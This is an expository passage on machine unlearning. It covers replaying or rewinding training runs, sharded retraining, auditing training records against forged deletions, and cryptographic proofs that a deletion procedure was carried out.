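Without its certificate, rewinding is an ordinary approximate method and can be judged by how close it comes to retraining. In a second experiment, Mu and Klabjan trained a ResNet-18 to classify photos of 100 celebrities as male or female, then deleted about 2% of the data, all from a few of the celebrities. They measured accuracy as the probability that the model ranks a random photo from one class above a random photo from the other. On the deleted photos, the original model scored 0.999 and the retrained model 0.946.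 Without noise, replaying the last 7% of the run gave 0.968, and replaying 44% gave 0.952. But replaying more of the run did not steadily improve the results, as replaying 26% or 63% gave about 0.88, well below the retrained model.

Mu and Klabjan count a larger drop in scores on the deleted photos as better forgetting. But if the target is the score of a retrained model, 0.88 is further from it than 0.968. The noise they added lowered the scores on the deleted photos further, but part of that drop is general damage, because scores on other photos also fell.

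Replaying 44% of the face run took 2.1 hours, compared with 4.6 hours for the original training. The Hessian-free method needed 4.2 days of training to prepare its vectors in advance, and only for the examples that Mu and Klabjan already planned to delete.

### Rewinding or descending with SGD

Full-batch gradient descent takes too much compute for most large models. *Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) extends the guarantee to SGD, where two runs can also drift apart because they draw different minibatches. The proof pairs the random draws so that the two runs' minibatches match as closely as possible. This limits the *average* distance between the final weights to some $\Sigma$, but a particular pair of runs could end further apart.

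The distance in a single run can exceed its average, $\Sigma$, so the proof uses Markov's inequality to show that it exceeds $\Sigma/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Adding enough noise to cover a distance of $\Sigma/\delta$ gives certified unlearning with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $2\delta$. For $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this takes 100,000 times as much noise as would be needed if the distance could never exceed $\Sigma$.

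How much rewinding reduces the noise depends on the shape of the loss. The table shows results for a run of 1,000 steps, calculated with the formulas for SGD that keeps the weights inside a fixed region. The nonconvex results are calculated assuming $\eta\beta = 0.01$. A strongly convex loss curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction, and those results are calculated assuming that this amount times $\eta$ is also 0.01.

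| Loss | Noise left after replaying 500 steps | Noise left after replaying 900 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nonconvex, as in neural networks | 99% | 63% |
| Convex | 50% | 10% |
| Strongly convex | 7.5% | 0.4% |

With a strongly convex loss, each step on the remaining data shrinks the difference that the deleted examples made to the model's parameters. For a given amount of noise, the number of steps to replay therefore levels off as the original run gets longer.

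An owner can also fine-tune the final weights on the remaining data, which is a standard baseline in unlearning research. *Descent-to-Delete*, an older method, turns this into certified unlearning by adding noise at the end. For strongly convex losses, Mu and Klabjan prove a better guarantee for this approach than for rewinding. The noise grows with $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ instead of $1/\delta$, which makes it about 300 times smaller at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ if all else is equal. The approach works because the loss has one lowest point, and both further training and retraining move the weights toward it. But SGD keeps fluctuating around that point, so some noise is still necessary however long the owner trains. If the original starting weights were already close to the lowest point, further training may take as long as retraining.

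Neural networks have neither the lowest point nor the guarantee. Once a network is trained, its gradient on the remaining data is often close to zero, so further training barely changes the weights. That seems to have happened with the face classifier. In the hospital experiment, descending moved the weights further from both the original and the retrained model, while rewinding moved them closer to the retrained one. For the face classifier, rewinding reduced accuracy on the deleted photos but hardly changed the distance to the retrained weights. The evidence therefore favors rewinding a neural network over fine-tuning it, but it comes from a few experiments with mixed results.

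### Replaying a run exactly

A replay needs no noise if it starts before the first use of any deleted example and repeats everything else exactly. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) presents a system that does this for language models. The model's owner has to install it before training, because an ordinary run does not record enough for an exact replay.

During training, a GPU typically processes a few examples at a time, called a *microbatch*, and adds up the gradients of several microbatches before it updates the weights. For each microbatch, the system writes a record of 32 bytes:

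| Field | Bytes | Use in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Tag for the ordered list of examples | 8 | Checks that the list is the right one |
| Random seed | 8 | Repeats random choices |
| Learning rate | 4 | Repeats the step size |
| Update number | 4 | Assigns the microbatch to the right update |
| Number of examples | 2 | Checks the size of the microbatch |
| Flags | 2 | Mark where an update happens |
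| Checksum | 4 | Detects damage to the record |

A separate file lists the examples in each microbatch. Checkpoints account for nearly all the storage. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, a single checkpoint took 11.1 GB, while the log and the list together took 4.1 MB.

When a deletion request arrives, the owner finds the first update that used any of the deleted examples and loads the latest checkpoint from before that update. The owner also copies the training data without the deleted rows. The software then replays the logged updates, filling each deleted example's slot with a dummy text whose loss has weight zero. It does this before looking anything up, so it never needs the deleted text.

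Several details keep the deletion from disturbing the other examples:

- The loss is a sum over examples, not an average, so removing one does not change the weight of the others.
- Every microbatch has its own seed. With one long stream of random numbers, a change in one microbatch could alter the random choices in all later ones.
- If every example behind an update is gone, the software skips the update. AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, would otherwise move the weights even with a gradient of zero, because it also uses past gradients and gradually shrinks the weights.

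Abdullah X compared each replay with a separate run from the same checkpoint, which used the same dummies but had the full dataset available. The final weights were identical to the last bit, and so was the state of the optimizer:

| Model | Numbers compared | Examples deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 162,322,944 | Four requests: 20 early, 203 from the middle, 203 late, and 1,013 at random, out of 20,256 |
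| Pythia 2.8B | 2,775,208,960 | 1,013 at random, out of 20,256 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,498,482,688 | 400 out of 4,000 |

If every step is deterministic, the two runs must give equal results, because they start in the same state and do the same arithmetic. The experiments confirm that the software achieves this with billions of weights and that the replay works without the deleted rows. They are a weaker check on the software's logic, because the two runs share most of their code and a bug in the shared part would affect both in the same way.

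All three models had finished their main training before the recorded run began. The system replayed only an additional stage of training on one GPU, so any influence from the earlier training remained. Abdullah X has not shown exact replay for large training runs, which use many GPUs and whose results depend on the order in which the GPUs combine their numbers. Changing the type of GPU or the software version can also prevent an exact replay, which matters even more when an outsider tries to repeat the run.

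In the Llama experiment, the replay removed the deleted examples' contribution exactly, but that contribution also seems to have been small. The examples came from TOFU, the benchmark about fictional authors, and the learning rate never rose above $10^{-7}$. After training, the model assigned an average probability of only 0.17 to the right answers about authors in the part of the dataset to be kept, compared with 0.88 for a published model trained on that part. Its scores on the deleted authors were almost the same before and after deletion.

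### Three ways to train on the same remaining data

If an owner retrained normally, the remaining examples would move up to fill the slots left by the deleted ones. This would change which examples share a microbatch, the number of updates and the learning rate applied to each example. A third option is to drop the deleted rows from their microbatches without moving anything else, but this changes the shape of the microbatches and therefore how the GPU rounds.

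Abdullah X tried all three on Pythia 160M, always from the same checkpoint. The table gives the distance between the final weights and those of the run with dummies.

| Examples deleted | Updates replayed | Dropping the rows | Repacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 early | 1,266 | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203 from the middle | 1,016 | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203 late | 516 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013 at random | 1,266 | 3.24 | 3.19 |

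Deleting 20 examples led to about the same distances as deleting 1,013. The distances follow the length of the replay much more closely than the amount of data removed. The largest distance averages only about 0.00025 per weight, but the models being compared all trained on the same remaining examples.

Any of the three could serve as the retrained model. A person whose record was deleted has no obvious reason to prefer one over another, since none of them was trained on the record after the checkpoint. But the verification error of an approximate method could differ by several units depending on which one the owner chooses as the reference. Abdullah X claims only that an owner has to name the target before calling a deletion exact, not that the version with dummies is the right one. The version with dummies has a practical advantage, since anyone with the same log, data and equipment can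 reproduce it bit for bit.

### How much of the run the owner has to repeat

The replay has to start before the first deleted example, so how much of the run the model's owner can skip depends on where that example lies. If $k$ deleted examples lie at random positions in a single pass through the data, they divide the run into $k + 1$ stretches with the same average length. The owner can skip only the first stretch, which is on average $1/(k+1)$ of the run.

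With several epochs, the savings are smaller still, because SGD uses every example during the first epoch. Over $E$ epochs, the average saving is $1/(E(k+1))$:

| Deleted examples | Saved in a one-epoch run | Saved in a five-epoch run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 9 | 10% | 2% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.2% |

These figures assume a checkpoint immediately before the first deleted example. Real checkpoints are further apart, which reduces the savings. In the Pythia 2.8B experiment, the random request first affected the third of 1,266 updates, so the replay began at the start. It took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

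Handling deletion requests together greatly reduces the amount of retraining. If 99 requests arrive one at a time during the life of a one-epoch model, replaying the run for each takes the equivalent of nearly 50 full runs. Waiting and replaying once for all of them takes about one, but the first people to ask wait longest. After each replay, the owner also has to replace the old checkpoints from later in the run, because the deleted examples influenced them. Abdullah X tested only single requests.

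Replay is much more attractive if the deleted data came late in training. Language models are often trained in several stages, and an owner who used private data in only one of them can return to the checkpoint before that stage and replay training from there without the deleted data.

Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, studies this situation but edits the final model instead. The models first learned private facts, and safety training then taught them to refuse questions about the same subjects. Model State Arithmetic uses a single multiplier to account for how later training affects an earlier change to the model. Sweeney proves that no single multiplier can remove the error if later training also altered the direction of that change.

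Sweeney estimates the missing correction by running the safety training once more, from a point on the opposite side of the earlier checkpoint, and comparing the two results. The corrected edit preserved refusals better than plain subtraction in all 60 trials on three small language models. The average improvement was between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the unedited model and 1 is a model trained without the private facts.

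But running the safety training once from the earlier checkpoint would take the same amount of computation and produce the model that the edit tries to imitate. Sweeney's reason for editing is to preserve particular characteristics of the deployed model that a retrained one would not share, but that is little advantage to someone who wants data removed.

### Splitting the data in advance

Replay takes so long because every example can influence everything that comes after it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method that limits this influence, called SISA for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. This is the sharded training mentioned earlier as a form of exact unlearning. Each shard of the data has its own model, so a deletion requires retraining only one. All the models vote on how to classify a new input. With 20 shards, one deletion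 takes about a twentieth as long as full retraining.

Slicing saves more time within a shard. The model trains on one slice of the shard, then on two, and so on until it has the whole shard. The owner saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. After a deletion, training resumes from the checkpoint saved before the affected slice was added. With 50 slices, this is up to 25.5 times faster than retraining the shard, with the maximum reached when the example was in the last slice. The average speedup is about 1.5 times, because the owner can skip only the early stages, which use the least data.

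The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. Eight random requests affect about a third of 20 shards on average, and 39 requests affect 86%. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues found the following:

| Dataset | Requests | Speed-up over retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| SVHN (photos of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
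| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

The ImageNet figure counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's top five guesses. Each of the 20 models trained on only a twentieth of the photos, which left few examples for each of the 1,000 classes, and voting did not make up for it. More shards would speed up deletion but weaken each model. Bourtoule and colleagues estimate that sharding stops saving time once there are about three deletion requests per shard.

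Transfer learning, in which each model starts from one already trained on other data, reduced the accuracy loss on complex tasks to about 2 points. The shards then isolate only the data added later, so a request to remove a record from the starting model's data affects every shard.

An owner who can predict who will ask for deletion can group those people's examples together, so that fewer shards need retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues consider a company that operates in several countries, where people differ in how likely they are to make such requests. Placing the examples most likely to be deleted near the end of the run would similarly shorten replay.

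*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that methods like SISA are generally impractical for large language models, because even partial retraining takes too much computation. SISA's voting also requires running every model for each answer. Abdullah X describes newer designs that keep the large model fixed and isolate data in small additions to it. One, S3T, trains a sequence of small components on separate parts of the data, and another, LMEraser, gives each part of the private data its own adjustable prompt. As with transfer learning, deletion is exact only for data that went into the additions.

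SISA gives exact unlearning only if the owner actually trained the models separately and retrained the affected one. Bourtoule and colleagues assume the owner is honest and offer the training procedure as the evidence that a record is gone.

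## Whether a training record can prove that an example was not used

An outside auditor who doubts that the owner replayed a run or retrained a shard can ask for the training record, repeat some of the steps, and check that they lead to the recorded checkpoints and that the deleted example appears in none of the listed minibatches. A record can pass both checks even if the model trained on the example, because a different set of examples can sometimes lead to the same checkpoints, or to checkpoints so close that the auditor can't tell the difference.

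### How an auditor checks a record

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed the standard check for another purpose, which was to settle who had trained a model. The question comes up when someone steals a model and claims it as their own, or when an owner pays others to do part of the training and wants to know that they did the work. During training, the owner saves

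- a checkpoint at regular intervals,
- the list of examples in every minibatch,
- a digital fingerprint of those examples, which no longer matches if anyone changes them, and
- settings such as the learning rate.

The owner signs the record and can have it time-stamped. The auditor then works through it as follows:

1. Check the starting weights. If the owner says they were random, a statistical test shows whether they look like draws from the stated distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs a record of its own.
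2. In each epoch, find the intervals between checkpoints over which the weights moved furthest.
3. Load the checkpoint at the start of each of these intervals, compare the examples with their fingerprints, and repeat the training steps up to the next checkpoint.
4. Measure the distance between the recomputed and the recorded weights. Accept the record if this distance is below a threshold every time.

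An auditor checking a deletion request must examine the starting weights. If the run began from a pretrained model with no training record, the deleted example may have been in that model's training data.

Jia and colleagues check the largest updates in a training record because real updates tend to be small, and a thief who fakes a record with little computation is likely to leave large jumps in it. But a deletion audit concerns the few steps that used one example, and those steps may be of ordinary size.

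Those steps are also easy to miss. *Unrolling SGD* trains a ResNet-18 for five epochs of about 1,562 steps each. Suppose the owner saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and the auditor repeats one randomly chosen interval per epoch, or 6.4% of the run. The chance that these intervals include any of the five steps that used a given picture is $1 - (1 - 0.064)^5$, or 28%. Even an auditor who could recognise every false step would therefore miss a false claim about one picture 72% of the time. Repeating every step would avoid this problem, but it takes as much computation as the training did.

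When checkpoints are 100 steps apart, small differences build up before the auditor compares anything, so the threshold has to allow for them. Saving a checkpoint at every step avoids this but takes far more storage.

### Why recomputed weights rarely match exactly

Computers round arithmetic results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. GPU software often runs short speed tests before a computation to pick the fastest available method, a process called *auto-tuning*. Different methods add numbers in different orders, so the same training step can give slightly different weights when repeated.

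Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this reproduction error in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They trained four small models on census data, handwritten digits, pictures and film reviews, recomputed each recorded step ten times, and noted the largest distance from the recorded weights. The table shows their results for LeNet, a small image classifier, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The first four rows are for minibatches of 100 and the usual 32-bit numbers (float32).

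| Recomputation | Largest reproduction error |
|---|---|
| Same GPU | $10^{-8}$ |
| Different type of GPU | $10^{-7}$ |
| Same GPU, deterministic mode | 0 |
| Different type of GPU, deterministic mode | $10^{-6}$ |
| Training partly in float16 | $9 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Training partly in bfloat16 | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ |

Deterministic mode turns off auto-tuning, which keeps the order of operations the same on one GPU. Another type of GPU may implement each operation differently. Float16 and bfloat16 are 16-bit formats that make training faster but less precise. Bfloat16 keeps the fewest digits and had the largest errors, up to $6 \times 10^{-4}$ for an image classifier with 5.7 million weights.

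Minibatch size changed the error by at most a factor of ten. Model size did not predict the error. In float32, a language classifier with 658,000 weights had larger errors than the image classifier, which had almost nine times as many weights.

An auditor therefore has trouble choosing a threshold. Suppose the auditor repeats a few steps on one GPU, finds errors of $10^{-8}$, and sets the threshold there. An honest owner who trained on another type of GPU may be off by $10^{-6}$ and would fail. Raising the threshold to $10^{-6}$ would let this owner pass, along with any dishonest owner whose false steps are off by less than that. Suliman and colleagues recommend measuring the reproduction error for each set-up, but the auditor may not have the owner's hardware. The errors are also hard to predict because the GPU maker's software is closed-source.

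As a rule of thumb, Jia and colleagues suggest a much looser threshold, equal to the average size of a few training updates. An auditor who applied it to single steps would accept many steps in which the listed examples account for none of the change in the model's weights.

### One record, two sets of examples

The check was meant to stop an outsider who has only the final model and would have to invent every checkpoint that led to it. Thudi and colleagues point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a model owner who wants to fake a deletion already has a genuine record and only has to change the steps that used the deleted example. *Forging* means presenting a record that keeps the same checkpoints but lists other examples in place of those really used.

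A model's owner may want to avoid retraining to save computation or to keep a model whose behaviour they know. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) give an example with a single weight and a loss with two valleys. Changing the first of 20 training points moves the final weight from about $-2$ to about $2$. A retrained network could likewise end up with quite different weights.

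Forging is possible because SGD averages the gradients in a minibatch. In the one-weight model with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w - x)^2$, the average gradient is $w$ minus the average of the examples. The minibatches {10, 2} and {4, 8} both average 6, so they move the weight by the same amount from any starting point. If SGD used 10 and 2, a record that lists 4 and 8 instead still passes with zero error.

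A network with millions of weights has millions of averages to match, so exact agreement is far less likely. But an auditor with a threshold above zero accepts approximate agreement, and large minibatches make that easier. Let $\mu$ be the average update over all the data that the owner might draw, and $\sigma^2$ the total variance of the update from a single example. An average over $b$ examples has variance $\sigma^2 / b$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the update $u$ from a random minibatch satisfies

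$$\Pr[\lVert u - \mu \rVert \ge \epsilon] \le q, \qquad q = \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\epsilon^2}$$

Two updates that both lie within $\epsilon$ of $\mu$ are within $2\epsilon$ of each other, so either minibatch can stand in for the other at a threshold of $2\epsilon$. If a second dataset holds $n$ minibatches, Thudi and colleagues put the probability that it contains a stand-in for every step of an $m$-step record at no less than

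$$\big[(1 - q)(1 - q^n)\big]^m$$

where $q$ now uses the largest variance along the run. As the minibatches grow, $q$ goes to zero and this probability goes to one.

Their main theorem builds on this bound and holds for any threshold above zero. It assumes that the owner can choose the minibatch size and keep drawing new examples without limit. Under these assumptions, almost every dataset is part of a larger finite dataset that can be forged using a second dataset that shares no examples with it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that one cannot determine whether a model trained on a given example from its final weights or even from the whole series of checkpoints.

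The theorem's conditions are far from those of ordinary training. The bound gives no information unless $b$ is larger than $\sigma^2 / \epsilon^2$. If the learning rate is 0.01 and gradients vary by about 1 between examples, then $\sigma = 0.01$, and a threshold of $10^{-6}$ would require a minibatch of more than 400 million examples. MNIST has 60,000. The theorem also concerns a larger dataset that contains the owner's data, and the owner may not have used that larger dataset in the run under audit. Finally, the theorem assumes that the chance of drawing any particular example is zero, but Suliman and colleagues note that the number of possible digital pictures is finite.

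The theorem proves that no general rule based on records alone can work for every dataset, but not that a particular owner can forge a particular run. The evidence that forging can work in practice comes from an experiment by Thudi and colleagues with LeNet on MNIST. With large minibatches, their forged steps had a per-step error of about $10^{-6}$, before any hardware noise. When the stand-ins came from only 1,000 examples, the error was still below $10^{-4}$. They tested a sample of individual steps and describe the results as initial.

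### What this means for definitions of unlearning

Thudi and colleagues argue that forging invalidates approximate unlearning as a definition. If a model counts as unlearned whenever its weights *could* have come from training without the deleted example, an owner who can forge a record of such training meets the definition without doing anything to the model. They also argue that an owner can only show that it ran a suitable procedure.

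The objection is decisive against a definition of unlearning based on which weights are possible. It is weaker against definitions that compare distributions of weights, as exact and certified unlearning do. Suppose the data are 10, 2, 4 and 8, training takes one step towards the average of a random pair, and the owner has to delete the 10. The pairs without the 10 average 3, 5 and 6, and the pairs that include it average 6, 7 and 9. A step towards 6 could come from 4 and 8 or from 2 and 10, so it doesn't show whether the 10 was used. But the distribution of possible steps changes when the 10 is removed from the data, so comparing distributions can still show whether a procedure removes its effect.

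Thudi and colleagues anticipate this reply. They say that where forging is possible, one could change how often training on the second dataset draws each minibatch until the distributions match too. But this procedure chooses minibatches because they resemble the ones that held the deleted example, so it wouldn't count as retraining under any sensible definition. Like certificates, the definition depends on the reference procedure, and it still works if it specifies exactly how retraining draws its minibatches.

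Someone still has to check whether the owner followed that procedure, and a list of checkpoints can't show how the owner chose the minibatches. Thudi and colleagues make the same point about certified unlearning. Its mathematical guarantee doesn't help the person asking for deletion unless the owner ran the certified algorithm.

### Accepting only a perfect match

In the doctoral thesis *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, Baluta (2023) argues that an auditor should tolerate no error. Training is deterministic when the random seed, software and hardware are the same, so a difference of a single bit is grounds for suspicion. Baluta is concerned with copyright disputes, in which a company might use a forged record to deny having trained on a work. The argument also appeared in a conference paper with four colleagues, *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023).

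Under this rule, a forger needs two minibatches with exactly the same average gradient. Let $G$ be a matrix with one column per training example, holding that example's gradient at some checkpoint. Two different minibatches of equal size can have the same gradient only if

$$Gz = 0$$

for some $z$ that is not all zeros and whose entries are $1$, $-1$ or $0$. The entry is $1$ for an example that is only in the original minibatch and $-1$ for one that is only in the stand-in. In the one-weight model at $w = 0$, the examples 10, 2, 4 and 8 have gradients $-10$, $-2$, $-4$ and $-8$, and $z = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ is a solution. If the columns of $G$ are linearly independent, no solution exists, and nobody can forge that step with examples from the dataset.

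Ordinary floating-point numbers make this test awkward because adding the examples in a minibatch in a different order can change its gradient. Baluta therefore uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point and give the same sum in any order. Every such number is a whole multiple of a smallest unit, so the test can look at just whether each multiple is odd or even. If the columns are independent on the odd-even pattern alone, no $z$ of the required kind exists. The test took about 21 minutes per checkpoint on average.

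All the checkpoints that Baluta sampled were unforgeable in this sense. There were 25 from LeNet trained on MNIST, and 25 from a small ResNet and five from a small VGG network, both trained on CIFAR-10. Thudi and colleagues had found forging practical in the LeNet set-up, but they used a different threshold. One unforgeable step that used the deleted example is enough to expose a forged record, because the owner has to replace the example everywhere it was used.

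The proof applies only when the stand-ins come from the original dataset and training uses fixed-point arithmetic, which most training doesn't. It also fails if the dataset contains two identical examples, because their columns are then the same and a $z$ with $1$ for one copy and $-1$ for the other solves the equation.

Baluta also found that differences of only $10^{-14}$ grew over five epochs until the final models clearly differed, and takes this as a reason not to excuse small errors. But those differences came from adding the same numbers in a different order, which is harmless, so an honest replay of the whole run on another GPU could also end at a clearly different model. If an auditor starts each check from a recorded checkpoint, the differences don't have time to grow.

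Whether it is reasonable to demand zero error depends on the hardware. Suliman and colleagues got a perfect match in deterministic mode on the same GPU, and Abdullah X's system, described in the previous section, replayed runs bit for bit on one GPU. Neither result shows that an auditor with different hardware could get an exact match. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) aims to make results match across GPU types. The model owner trains in higher precision, rounds intermediate results, and gives the auditor information about the rounding.

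*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) showed that software can predict and reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly when running a finished model. If the same became possible for training, an auditor could require a perfect match across different hardware, and the forging theorem would no longer apply because it needs a threshold above zero.

### How far forged steps stand out from noise

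Until then, an auditor has to check whether forged steps have larger errors than honest ones. Suliman and colleagues tested the known forging methods on the same models whose reproduction error they had measured. When a forger had to replace the whole minibatch, the per-step error was at least 10,000 times the largest reproduction error in float32 and float16 for every model they tried, and still about 100 times in bfloat16. An auditor who has measured the reproduction error would easily catch such a forgery.

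For LeNet in float32, this implies forged errors of at least about $10^{-4}$, well above the $10^{-6}$ that Thudi and colleagues reported. The two figures are hard to compare because the error depends on the minibatch size and the stage of training. The lower figure would matter in practice because an auditor could detect an error of $10^{-6}$ on the owner's own GPU, where honest errors are around $10^{-8}$, but not on another type of GPU in deterministic mode.

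A deletion request from one person usually affects only one example in a minibatch, so the forger can replace that example and keep the others. The error is then at most $\eta / b$ times the distance between the gradients of the deleted example and its replacement, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $b$ is the minibatch size. With $\eta = 0.01$, $b = 2{,}000$ and a distance of 1, the error is at most $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Once the model has learned both examples, their gradients are small, and so is the distance between them. If the distance falls to 0.001, the error is at most $5 \times 10^{-9}$, less than the reproduction error on a single GPU.

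Suliman and colleagues' measurements fit this arithmetic. Replacing one example produced an error between about ten and nearly 100,000 times the reproduction error, depending on the example and the stage of training. In bfloat16, with one example in 100 replaced, the error was sometimes no larger than the reproduction error. The forgery was harder to detect when the model's loss on the example was lower.

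The variation helps the auditor somewhat, because the owner has to replace the example in every epoch, including the first, when the model has not yet learned the example and its gradient is still large. Over five epochs, the auditor may miss the last four false steps but detect the first. The auditor therefore gains most from recomputing the first epoch in full. This advantage is likely to be smaller if training started from a pretrained model that already did well on the example.

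Suliman and colleagues also asked whether a forger could get an exact match by inventing data. For fully connected networks and minibatches of one, they prove that this is impossible, because the gradient determines the example. For larger minibatches, they prove that infinitely many exact matches exist if

$$d\,b > d_1 (d + b)$$

where $d$ is the number of input features and $d_1$ the number of units in the first hidden layer. With 784 pixels, as in MNIST, and 100 hidden units, a minibatch of 115 is large enough.

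But these matches may contain pixel values that no image file can store. Finding a match made of valid images is much harder, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that it is computationally infeasible. An auditor should therefore check that every listed example contains only values that real data could have. This check is weaker for data such as laboratory measurements, which can take almost any value within a range.

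### How rare suitable stand-ins are

Dixit and colleagues measure how much choice a forger has in replacing a deleted example. They consider all possible data points, including ones nobody has collected, and bound the volume of the region where a point's gradient is within $\epsilon$ of the deleted example's gradient.

Alice's record from the first section, $x = 1, y = 2$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, gives an example of such a region. At $w = 0$, the gradient of any record is $-xy$, so every record with $xy = 2$, such as $x = 2, y = 1$, has the same gradient as hers. These records form a curve, which has no area. A point picked at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing on it, but anyone who knows the equation can write down as many points on it as they like.

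Allowing an error of $\epsilon$ widens the curve into a thin band. For linear regression with $d$ features, Dixit and colleagues prove that the band takes up at most

$$\frac{d}{d-1} \cdot \frac{\epsilon}{R^2}$$

of a cylinder of radius $R$ in the space of possible records, and that its share shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^d$ once $\epsilon$ is small enough. The stand-in's features have to point in nearly the same direction as the original's, or directly away from it, and in many dimensions very few points do. One-layer networks follow the same pattern. If the regression model has a constant term, as most do, the original record is the only exact match.

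For more general models, the bound is proportional to

$$\epsilon^{(d - r)/2}$$

where $r$ is the number of directions in which one can change the data with little effect on the gradient. With $d = 10$ and $r = 2$, a threshold ten times smaller makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. The proof assumes that the gradient varies smoothly with the data and that $r$ is less than $d$ throughout the region. If $r$ were equal to $d$, the gradient might hardly respond to the data at all, and almost any nearby point could serve as a stand-in.

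The bound is less useful for large inputs than the exponent suggests. Its constant contains a factor of $24^d$, and Dixit and colleagues show that if $\epsilon$ stays fixed, the bound can grow without limit as $d$ increases, even when $r$ is small compared with $d$. The threshold $\epsilon$ therefore has to be stricter for more detailed data.

Dixit and colleagues conclude that a forger would have to use highly unusual data, which an auditor could find with statistical tests on the listed minibatches. These tests may detect invented data, especially if the forger replaced many examples, but a single odd record among thousands of ordinary ones is weak statistical evidence. The tests do not help if the replacements are real examples from the same dataset, as in Thudi and colleagues' experiments, because those examples are not unusual. An auditor has to catch such forgeries by their per-step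 error, which is smallest when the forger replaces one example in a large minibatch.

### Auditing one person's request

Given the replies, an owner probably could not forge a record for a large part of its training data and get past a careful auditor. Checking one person's removal request is much harder. The record would contain few false steps, each would involve a small fraction of a minibatch, and late in training the error may be no larger than hardware noise. Large language models usually train in bfloat16 and with large minibatches, both of which make forgery easier. The largest model that Suliman and colleagues tested had 5.7 million weights, so it is unknown how well their results apply to large language models.

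If two people supplied the same record, swapping one copy for the other leaves every gradient unchanged, so recomputation cannot reveal the swap even when the auditor requires a perfect match. Thudi and colleagues ask whether the model's owner may fairly leave the model as it is in this case.

Whether a training record can prove that an example was not used depends on how often each example was used. In the one-weight model, with a learning rate of 0.1, training on 10, 10 and 2 takes the weight from 0 to 1.91. Retraining without one of the 10s takes it from 0 to 1.1. An owner who keeps the first model and lists the remaining 10 twice in the training record has therefore kept the extra influence of the deleted copy.

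An auditor could catch this lie by counting how often each example appears. Many runs use each example exactly once per epoch. If the record replaces a deleted example with another from the same dataset, the replacement appears twice in that epoch, and the auditor can see this without recomputing anything. Thudi and colleagues define forging without restricting the order of the data, so their theorem doesn't account for the once-per-epoch rule. Counting fails if the training procedure allows repeats, or if the replacement is an unused copy from outside the dataset.

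A dated copy of the original record would help more. If the owner had to deposit one before any deletion request, the auditor could look up which steps used the example. Genuine retraining would change nearly every checkpoint after the first of those steps, so the auditor could detect a forged record that reused the old checkpoints. Thudi and colleagues object that forbidding changes to a record is not enough, because the owner can always produce a new one. The auditor could address this by choosing the random seed for retraining after the request arrives. The seed would determine the starting weights and the data order, so the owner could not reuse the old checkpoints and would have to train again.

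An owner could still secretly include the deleted example in the new run, but doing so would no longer save any computation. However, these rules require full retraining, or a replay from before the example's first use, for every batch of requests. An auditor can't use them to verify the faster approximate methods, whose final weights do not come from an ordinary training run on the remaining data. The auditor also has to repeat most of the run to be confident about one example.

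Thudi and colleagues recommend cryptographic proofs of computation, which would spare the auditor that work, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) is an attempt to make such proofs resistant to forging. But a proof that the owner computed correctly with certain data doesn't show where the data came from or why the owner chose them. Thudi and colleagues therefore expect auditors will also need rules about the origin of the training data.

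## Cryptographic proof that a deletion procedure was carried out

An auditor who recomputes training steps has to accept some error, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. A cryptographic proof removes the tolerance by showing that a stated computation on stated data produced exactly these weights. The model's owner produces the proof, and the auditor checks it without repeating the computation. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to deletion. The owner has to prove that it ran a deletion procedure that everyone had agreed on beforehand, and the auditor doesn't try to tell from the model's weights whether a record is gone.

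### Commitments, proofs and trusted hardware

A *commitment* fixes data without revealing it. The simplest kind is a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, so an owner who publishes the hash of its training data can't swap the data later without being detected.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone did a computation correctly, without revealing the private numbers in it. The training step on Alice's record, which moved the weight from 0 to 1, makes a small example. With $w$ for the old weight and $w'$ for the new one, the step consists of four equations:

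$$a = wx, \quad b = a - y, \quad c = bx, \quad w' = w - 0.5c$$

For Alice's record, $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, so $a = 0$, $b = -2$, $c = -2$ and $w' = 1$. Anyone who sees these numbers can check each equation. A zero-knowledge proof shows only that the owner knows numbers that satisfy all the equations. Proof systems do this by turning the equations into claims about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so a check at one random point, out of perhaps $2^{256}$, almost certainly exposes a false claim. The equations also include the hash computation, which ties $x$ and $y$ to the data the owner committed to.

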